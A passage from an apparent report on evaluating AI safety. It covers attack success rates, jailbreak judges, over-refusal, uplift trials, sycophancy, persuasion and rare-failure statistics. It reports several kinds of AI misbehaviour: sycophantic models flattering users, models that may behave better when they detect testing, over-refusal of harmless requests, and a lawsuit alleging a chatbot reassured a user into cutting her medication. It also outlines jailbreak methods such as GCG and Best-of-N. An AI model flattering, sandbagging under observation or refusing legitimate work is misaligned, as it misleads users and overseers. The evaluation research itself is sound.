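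Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions account for nearly as much variation in attack success as the choice of target model. In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target multiplies them by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The estimates rest on only three kinds of harm and five targets, and the full statistical model explains about 10% of the variation between attacks. They also count the choice of harm as part of the instructions, although some harms are predictably easier to elicit than others.

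The findings about examples and definitions are weaker still. The researchers compared templates that already had them with templates that did not, rather than adding or removing either. There were only five templates, and they differed in many other ways. The evidence for definitions was also the weakest statistically (p = 0.042). People wrote the original instructions for other people, but only a language model followed them in the experiment. Human testers might react differently to a definition, because it could give them ideas.

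Even so, the results are a good reason to publish a red team's instructions with its findings, as Feffer and colleagues recommend. Clara's red team could also try both kinds of instructions, giving some testers the list of four failures and asking others simply to find ways to frighten or endanger her. The judges would use the same definition for both groups.

### The strain on testers

Good testers spend their working day writing cruel things and reading the replies. Ganguli and colleagues consulted online safety specialists about how to protect testers and reviewers. They warned workers about the content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers, who read other people's conversations, could preview each one and skip it. The researchers also set up a group chat where reviewers could talk to colleagues, and surveyed them about their mood after every ten tasks. Reviewers generally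 reported little negative emotion, and some said the work was fun.

That is encouraging, but the survey was voluntary, and people who found the work upsetting may have stopped before answering it. The workers could also avoid the subjects that troubled them most. An expert hired specifically to test for child abuse or stalking can't avoid those subjects, and a caseworker may have clients whose lives resemble Clara's.

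With automation, fewer people have to write attacks, but someone still has to check the results. Feffer and colleagues used models for all the attacks and scoring, yet still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output. A red team should provide breaks, support and the right to refuse a topic, even when models write the prompts.

### Is red teaming for show?

A company can truthfully say it has red-teamed its product even if it chose an easy harm and gave a few testers only an afternoon. In 2024 Michael Feffer and colleagues published a survey called *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* Security theatre makes people feel safer without making them safer. The survey found that red teaming generally lacked structure and common standards, and it offered a list of questions for organisers to answer about their choices.

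Kennedy and colleagues accept that red teaming is not a complete solution and agree with some of the criticism. In-house testers may know too much about the product, be too similar to one another, or use the developer's categories of harm instead of the ones users would name. Standard lists of harms may also be too general for a particular country or product. Kennedy and colleagues propose bringing in the public and independent organisers, and they present their three events as proof that this can work.

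Public red-teaming events address the question of who does the testing, but they can also be for show. The organisers still decide what people attack, and they may choose a minor problem, such as a film guide that gives away endings. The developer also doesn't have to fix anything that participants find. Outsiders who test without an invitation risk losing access to the model. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that OpenAI had cut off their laboratory's access because the research involved harmful content.

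Anthropic's 2022 exercise is a better reply to the charge. Ganguli and colleagues trained safer models on the results, measured how much harder those models were to attack, and released the attacks for others to study. They also observed that most organisations have strong reasons not to publish such findings, which can be offensive or embarrassing. A company that tested its chatbot on Clara's case may not want to publish the prompts that worked, but it could still tell an independent auditor what it asked the testers to do and how many attacks succeeded before and after the fix.

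## What does a red-team result prove?

A successful attack proves that a system can fail in a particular way. Red teams often also report an attack success rate, which developers and researchers use to argue that one model is safer than another or that a fix has worked. These comparisons are often unsound because two rates can differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

### What an attack success rate estimates

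*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the success rate of red-team attacks to the survival rate in a drug trial. Just as the patients in a trial represent everyone who might take the drug, the attacks in a test represent a larger set of possible attacks. A reader can't interpret the success rate without knowing what that larger set is.

Four choices determine what the rate estimates. The first is the *goal distribution*, which is the set of harmful requests the test should represent and how common each is. For the chatbot that Clara's former partner might use, it could be an equal mix of requests for threats, false stories, her address and ways round a block. The second is the *success criteria* for judging the answers. The third is the *conditions*, such as what the attacker knows and which settings the chatbot runs with. The fourth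 is the rule for combining several attempts at the same goal into one result.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two quantities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails this requirement, however many patients were in the trials. *Measurement validity* means that each test measures the quantity it is supposed to. A test of political misuse fails this requirement if most of its questions are innocent.

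### The best of many attempts

Many published success rates measure the share of goals achieved in at least one attempt, rather than the share of attempts that worked. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of success per attempt became a 64% chance of at least one success over 50 independent attempts. Two testers could therefore correctly report 2% and 64% for the same chatbot.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation, which samples many answers under different settings, had a success rate of 89%. GCG, which uses an automated search to find odd strings of characters to add to a request, had a rate of 31%. But Generation Exploitation had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of success will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about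 98% of the time. The difference in success rates therefore can't show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack, though it may be.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 100 requests to two Llama 2 models to find out how much the settings mattered. They tried 49 combinations of settings and collected 49 answers per request under each. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under almost all the combinations. But the share of requests for which at least one of the 49 answers succeeded rose with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

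The average success rate for single attempts doesn't show how the chances are spread across requests. Two chatbots could each comply with 2% of single attempts on a set of 100 requests. If the first has a 2% chance of complying with every request, 50 tries at each will succeed at least once on about 64 of them. If the second always complies with two requests and never with the others, 50 tries at each will succeed on only those two. Raising the temperature made the Llama models more like the first chatbot. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of those that previously had no chance gained a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

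Repetition alone may explain much of the success of some elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues tried 17 jailbreaks (methods of getting round refusals) about 50 times each per request, but tried the plain request, without a jailbreak, only once. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so 83% and 88% are not exactly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks in the first study scored below 60%.

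Counting the best of many attempts is reasonable when the attacker can keep trying, as Clara's former partner can. But for a comparison to be fair, every attack and every model must get the same number of tries.

### Errors by judges

A judge can miss real successes and can flag answers that were actually failures. The rate it reports will on average be:

measured rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

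In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, but their measured rates are 60% and 46%. This would happen if the judge caught 90% of successes and wrongly flagged 30% of failures as successes for the first system, but 76% and 16% for the second. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is about 80% for both systems.

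False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If a judge catches 95% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, a true success rate of 1% will be measured as 5.9%, and about five in six flagged answers will be harmless. The problem is worse when an attack counts as successful if any of many attempts is flagged. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has about a 39% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 50.

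*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found evidence of this in real attacks. Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and tries again, had the highest success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Four automated judges also did little better than chance when checked against 6,642 human labels. However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result therefore applies to difficult answers and is too pessimistic for an ordinary test.

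Mu (2026) got much better results in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, which compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best method, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. The JADES team created the first set, which may have favoured their method, but they did not create the second. In the second set, which contained no plain refusals, more than a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes were failures according to the human labels.

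A red-team result therefore depends heavily on which judge scores the answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) used 596 human-labelled answers to compare a classifier trained for the task with three general chat models told to act as judges. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, while the chat models caught between 6% and 65%. Adding innocent-looking text around an unchanged harmful answer also reversed the chat models' verdicts at least 57% of the time.

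### Disagreements about what counts as harmful

Judges can also disagree because they apply different definitions of harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed one from earlier work or left the decision to the judge model.

Wan and colleagues collected 2,080 answers by testing 520 requests with two attacks on each of two Llama models. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 answers from one of the attacks, GCG. Her definition of success depended on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, an answer counted if it gave steps towards the goal, even if they wouldn't work. Fake news had to be plausible enough to cause harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. When one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear,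 two automated judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody.

By the human labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. Two of the eight automated judges disagreed about which model was weaker:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
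| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the annotator had not counted as successes. Nearly all of them were refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or other weapons. The success rate also depended on the cut-off. With one judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

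All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes. A different annotator might have labeled some of those 39 as failures. Large differences between attacks are much safer to rely on. For example, every judge ranked altering the model's parameters far above GCG.

### Attacks that succeed against acceptable models

Even with a perfect judge, a high success rate is weak evidence that a model is unsafe if the same method would also succeed against an acceptable model. Chu and colleagues tested models with 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, and models answered 80% to 94% of the requests in some categories without any jailbreak. One request asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions, which a well-behaved chatbot can explain. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the test's ten requests about political activities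 against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, clearly comply in two, and be borderline in seven.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a way to calculate how much a result should change an evaluator's mind. This is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security vendor's laboratory, and its example rates are invented, but anyone can check the arithmetic. It uses the *likelihood ratio*:

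likelihood ratio = P(result if the model is unsafe) / P(result if the model is acceptable)

The evaluator multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio, so a ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. Kaur compares two red-teaming procedures that each succeed against 90% of unsafe models. One also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models and the other against 85%. Kaur applies the ratio to failed attacks, and the same formula gives the figures for successful ones. The table starts from even odds that the model is unsafe.

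| Procedure and result | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10%, attack succeeds | 9 | 90% |
| 90% and 10%, attack fails | 0.11 | 10% |
| 90% and 85%, attack succeeds | 1.06 | 51% |
| 90% and 85%, attack fails | 0.67 | 40% |

A success with the second procedure raises the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 51%. Its failures are slightly more informative, but five in a row are still weaker evidence than one failure with the first procedure. An evaluator who knew only that both procedures had a 90% success rate against unsafe models could not tell which to trust.

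To estimate the 90%, evaluators need a *positive control*, a model they already know is unsafe. Clara's red team could use a copy of the chatbot without refusal training. If the testers could get threats from that copy in nine campaigns out of ten, their failure against the finished chatbot would be good evidence that its safeguards work. If they usually failed against the unsafe copy too, their failure against the finished chatbot might only mean that the red team was weak. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedure succeeds against them.

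The other rate is harder to estimate because someone must first decide which models are acceptable. A positive control can also mislead. If the finished chatbot detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, testers are less likely to expose an unsafe model than the control suggests.

Evaluators also have to count a campaign of 100 messages as one trial if the tester changed each message in response to the last. To run a second trial, the team has to start again with a different tester or a fresh random seed, without using what it learned the first time. Even a long series of failed attacks may prove little about very rare harms.

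### Refusals of harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Evaluators therefore need to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and what share of harmless requests it refuses, which is called *over-refusal*.

XSTest, a common test of whether models refuse safe requests, includes 250 safe prompts, many of which look dangerous. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example. The test also includes similarly structured unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well on both kinds just by reacting to alarming words.

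Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models. On XSTest, Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of harmless prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44%. They also used OR-Bench, a larger test of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, and the results there varied more:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
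|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so a model can be safe without refusing more harmless requests. Llama-3-8B refused a harmless message from a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). A sample of 21 is too small to rule out a moderate link, and most of these models are small and old. Still, the results show that an evaluator can't work out one rate from the other.

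Developers of newer models still face a trade-off between allowing malicious requests and refusing harmless ones. In cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose to keep blocking some harmless cybersecurity work for a wider safety margin. That may be sensible for a model with advanced hacking skills, but it can also block a security engineer who is trying to repair a flaw.

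### What a found failure leaves open

A failure that others can reproduce is strong evidence that the system is capable of it. Kaur gives this evidence a likelihood ratio of one divided by the chance of a false finding. If testers had a 1% chance of recording such a failure from a system that couldn't produce it, the ratio would be 100. A developer who sees the chatbot write a convincing threat to Clara can tell that something needs fixing without knowing how often the attack succeeds.

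A failure found by red-teaming doesn't show how often real users will encounter it, because the testers chose the requests. Kaur compared two popular sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and the attack prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use. The prompts may closely match what real attackers send, but nobody can currently check, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' requests.

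Severity is also uncertain, because many judges score only whether the model tried to comply. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, could count malicious code as harmful even if it would never run. To judge severity, someone with the right expertise has to check whether the code works, or whether Clara's employer would believe the false story.

A fix may also work only against the attacks that testers found. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested this year's leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed by experts. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas covering weapons and cyberattacks. Of the expert-designed jailbreaks, 385 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5, and none were against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This proves that Grok has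 a serious weakness, but it doesn't rule out vulnerabilities in the other two models, partly because the test left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies.

Timm and colleagues also tested the earlier version, Grok 4.3. In biology, ten of the experts' jailbreaks were universal for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5. A retest limited to biology would have looked like a complete success, but in each of the other four areas the new version had about as many universal jailbreaks as the old one, or more. Developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks, so Timm and colleagues rewrote published methods instead of copying them. Clara's red team could do the same when it retests.

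## What happens when people use the system?

A red team can show that a chatbot will write something dangerous, but not whether people will believe the answer or act on it. To find out what people do with a system, researchers run controlled trials like those for new drugs. They give some volunteers the AI system and the rest an alternative, then measure how each group does.

Suppose the pharmacy wants to know whether its dose assistant prevents mistakes. Customers who choose to use it may make fewer mistakes just because they are younger or more careful. The pharmacy therefore assigns people at random either to use the assistant or to keep their ordinary tools, such as the leaflet and a search engine, which are what customers would use without it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. The pharmacy also decides in advance what it will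 count, such as the share of people who choose the right dose. Measuring many things and picking the best result afterwards would make false alarms more likely, just as comparing many groups of customers does.

### Measuring uplift

When the concern is misuse, researchers want to know the *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the system than with the tools they already have. The simplest measure is the difference between the two groups, or arms, of the trial. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio instead:

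U = performance of people with the AI / performance of people without it

A value of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means that people do five times as well with the model. The ratio allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring systems, but it can mislead when success is rare. If a model raises the share of novices who succeed from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, U is 5, but only 4 more novices per 1,000 succeed. If it raises the share from 50% to 90%, U is only 1.8, but 400 more per 1,000 succeed. A trial should therefore report the result for each arm, so that readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference.

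The ratio is infinite if nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny, but in a small trial the result could easily be luck. If 3% of people can do a task unaided, there is a 47% chance that nobody in a comparison group of 25 will manage it.

Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI alone, to see whether the person adds anything or just passes on the model's answer. They recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Few published trials come close to that size. Of the nine public evaluations they list, four give no sample size and one had eight people per group. In one of Anthropic's trials, people's written plans for acquiring biological weapons scored 2.5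 times as high when they used Claude Opus 4, but someone who writes a better plan may still be unable to carry it out.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they ran an eight-week trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had access to the models.

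The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

This result doesn't rule out uplift. The ratio was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

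Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an *equivalence test* for such cases. Researchers decide in advance how much uplift would be too much, then test whether the data rule it out. Hong and colleagues' interval rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. Whether the trial is reassuring therefore depends on how much uplift would be dangerous, and experts have not agreed on that.

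Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On one task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models. That difference narrowly missed significance, but it was significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported a significant uplift.

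Under the inability argument, a very low test score would have ruled out substantial uplift. The models here scored high on biology tests but still gave novices little help. On one task, the models often got technical details wrong, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did no better. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands.

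The trial used models without their safety classifiers, so it doesn't show how well the companies' safeguards work. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating its results as an estimate of the worst that current models could do. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

Good answers can also fail to help people who mean no harm. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having a medical problem. In one of the ten scenarios, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a terrible headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. People without a model could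 use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. All the groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, but most of their choices were wrong.

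Bean and colleagues used the conversations to find out why people missed the right answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. In nine of those 16, the person never added more, whereas a doctor would have asked for it. Models also responded inconsistently. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

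Many people then failed to use a correct suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones. One person trusted the model because it "seemed pretty confident".

These results suggest that a company should first make the model ask about missing symptoms and explain which of its suggestions is the most urgent. It would then need another trial with people to see whether the changes worked. A company that saw only the 94.9% figure might try to improve the model's medical knowledge instead.

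### Flattery

Personal advice often has no right answer, so researchers have to measure how it changes people's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

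The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly gave half of them a chatbot that was about as flattering as leading commercial models, and gave the other half one that wasn't. People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict.

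A possible reason is that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper).

Telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a human made no significant difference, so a label is unlikely to solve the problem. People thought the flattering answers were better, trusted the chatbot that gave them more and were more eager to use it again, so a company that chose between the two chatbots by user satisfaction would pick the one that left people less willing to apologise.

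Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, and intending to apologise is easier than apologising. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the experiment isolates the effect of flattery but doesn't show whether people would have behaved better after talking to a friend, who might also have taken their side.

### Persuasion

Fraudsters and propagandists want to change what people believe and do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The discussions typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about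 something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | How much further AI shifted opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

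The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

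A company could therefore make its chatbot less persuasive by keeping its replies short, though a propagandist with direct access to the model could avoid this limit. It is less clear how much an attacker gains by tailoring messages to the victim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects from personalisation.

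The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a fundraising company raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Giving to charity is harmless, but the same persuasive skill could be used for fraud.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants from the political experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 answered. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A test that ends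 with the conversation can greatly overstate lasting influence. This matters less for fraud, because the victim only has to believe the story until they hand over the money.

### How far volunteers resemble the people at risk

The volunteers in Hong and colleagues' trial differed from real attackers in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They could work only during four-hour sessions, and they weren't allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker could work for years without these restrictions. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find.

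Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use a safer task that requires similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity and required knowledge, and checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. This is sensible, but researchers still have to guess how results from safe tasks apply to a dangerous one, because nobody can run the dangerous task to check.

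People in distress are also hard to study. Bean and colleagues' participants weren't ill, so they lacked the fear and pain that might change how someone describes a headache. Cheng and colleagues asked about fairly minor conflicts to avoid upsetting anyone. By contrast, Business Standard reported on a lawsuit in which parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their daughter to reduce her epilepsy medication and repeatedly reassured her as she described worrying symptoms. She later died. No court has yet established what role the chatbot played, and an ethics committee would not let researchers investigate by assigning a patient like her to a flattering chatbot.

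Trials vary greatly in cost. Participants in the biology trial attended an average of 37 sessions each in a fully equipped laboratory, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. In the medical advice trial, Bean and colleagues paid each of the 1,298 participants £2.25, or less than £3,000 in total. A company may not be able to repeat the biology trial for every model, but it would have difficulty arguing that a trial of medical advice is too expensive.

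Even cheap trials can be too slow to keep up with new models. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, but *Nature Medicine* published the paper in February 2026, after companies had replaced the models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. This looks unpromising, at least for medical advice. Bean and colleagues tested their three models on 236 examination questions about the same medical conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

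### Can simulated users replace people?

Researchers can also have a second model play the user. Simulating users is cheap and fast, and no real person is harmed if the chatbot gives terrible advice. Simulated users would be especially useful for studying people in crisis.

Bean and colleagues tried this with their medical scenarios. They told a model to act as the patient, gave it the same information as the human participants, and had it consult each of the three chatbots. They ran every scenario ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

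The simulated patients did much better than real people. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with about a third for people, and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43%. They also varied much less than real people given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. A model may make an unrealistically good patient because it can report every relevant symptom in clear sentences.

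Simulated patients were also mostly a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients chose the right action 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, people did so only about 3 points more often. With all three chatbots, how often simulated patients named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often people did. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios. The study also used only one kind of simulated patient and models from 2024. A newer model told to be forgetful, frightened or vague might be more realistic, but researchers would have to compare it with real people to find out.

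A simulated user, like a red team, can still expose a failure that the developer should fix. But Bean and colleagues' results give no reason to trust a simulation's estimate of how many real patients would get dangerous advice or follow it.

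## How can a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers be measured?

Suppose the pharmacy's dose assistant gives a dangerous dose once in 100,000 answers. At a million answers a day, that is ten dangerous doses daily, but a test with a few hundred questions will almost certainly find none. An evaluator can run a much larger test and count the failures. If that is too expensive to run, they can sample from a version of the model that fails more often and correct for the difference, or measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate the failure rate from that.

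### What a clean test rules out

A test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If failures occur independently with probability p, the chance that n answers contain none is (1 − p)^n. Evaluators usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After n answers without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, but at any higher rate the test would have found a failure more than 95% of the time.

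James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983 with an example that Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had the reaction. The rule puts the upper limit on the new agent's reaction rate at 3/167, or 1.8%, so it could still have caused the reaction 12 times as often as the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated the warning in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* because surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

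Kaur applies the rule to AI tests. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 harmful requests. If a model answers all of them safely, its rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. At a million answers a day, that would be about 5,700 harmful answers a day. The limit holds only for requests like those in the test, so it doesn't apply to ordinary questions or to attacks the test left out.

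The limit is much looser for small groups of users. If 5% of the pharmacy's 520 test questions came from customers who write in a second language, the evaluator has only 26 answers without a failure for that group. The assistant could still fail on about 11% of their questions.

Finding no failures also means less if the search was not thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, recommends asking of any study that reports no side effects how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If the pharmacy's judge catches only 60% of dangerous answers, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be nearly 1% even if the judge flags none of 520 answers.

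### How large the test has to be

The same formula gives the chance of a false all-clear, in which a model fails at some rate but the test finds no failures. Kaur calculates this chance for several failure rates and test sizes.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 answers contain no failure | Answers needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
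| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A clean result should therefore change an evaluator's estimate of a common failure's rate a lot, but barely change the estimate for a rare one. Suppose the evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 100 answers or once in 200. After 520 answers without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to 49.9%, while a single failure would raise it to about 67%.

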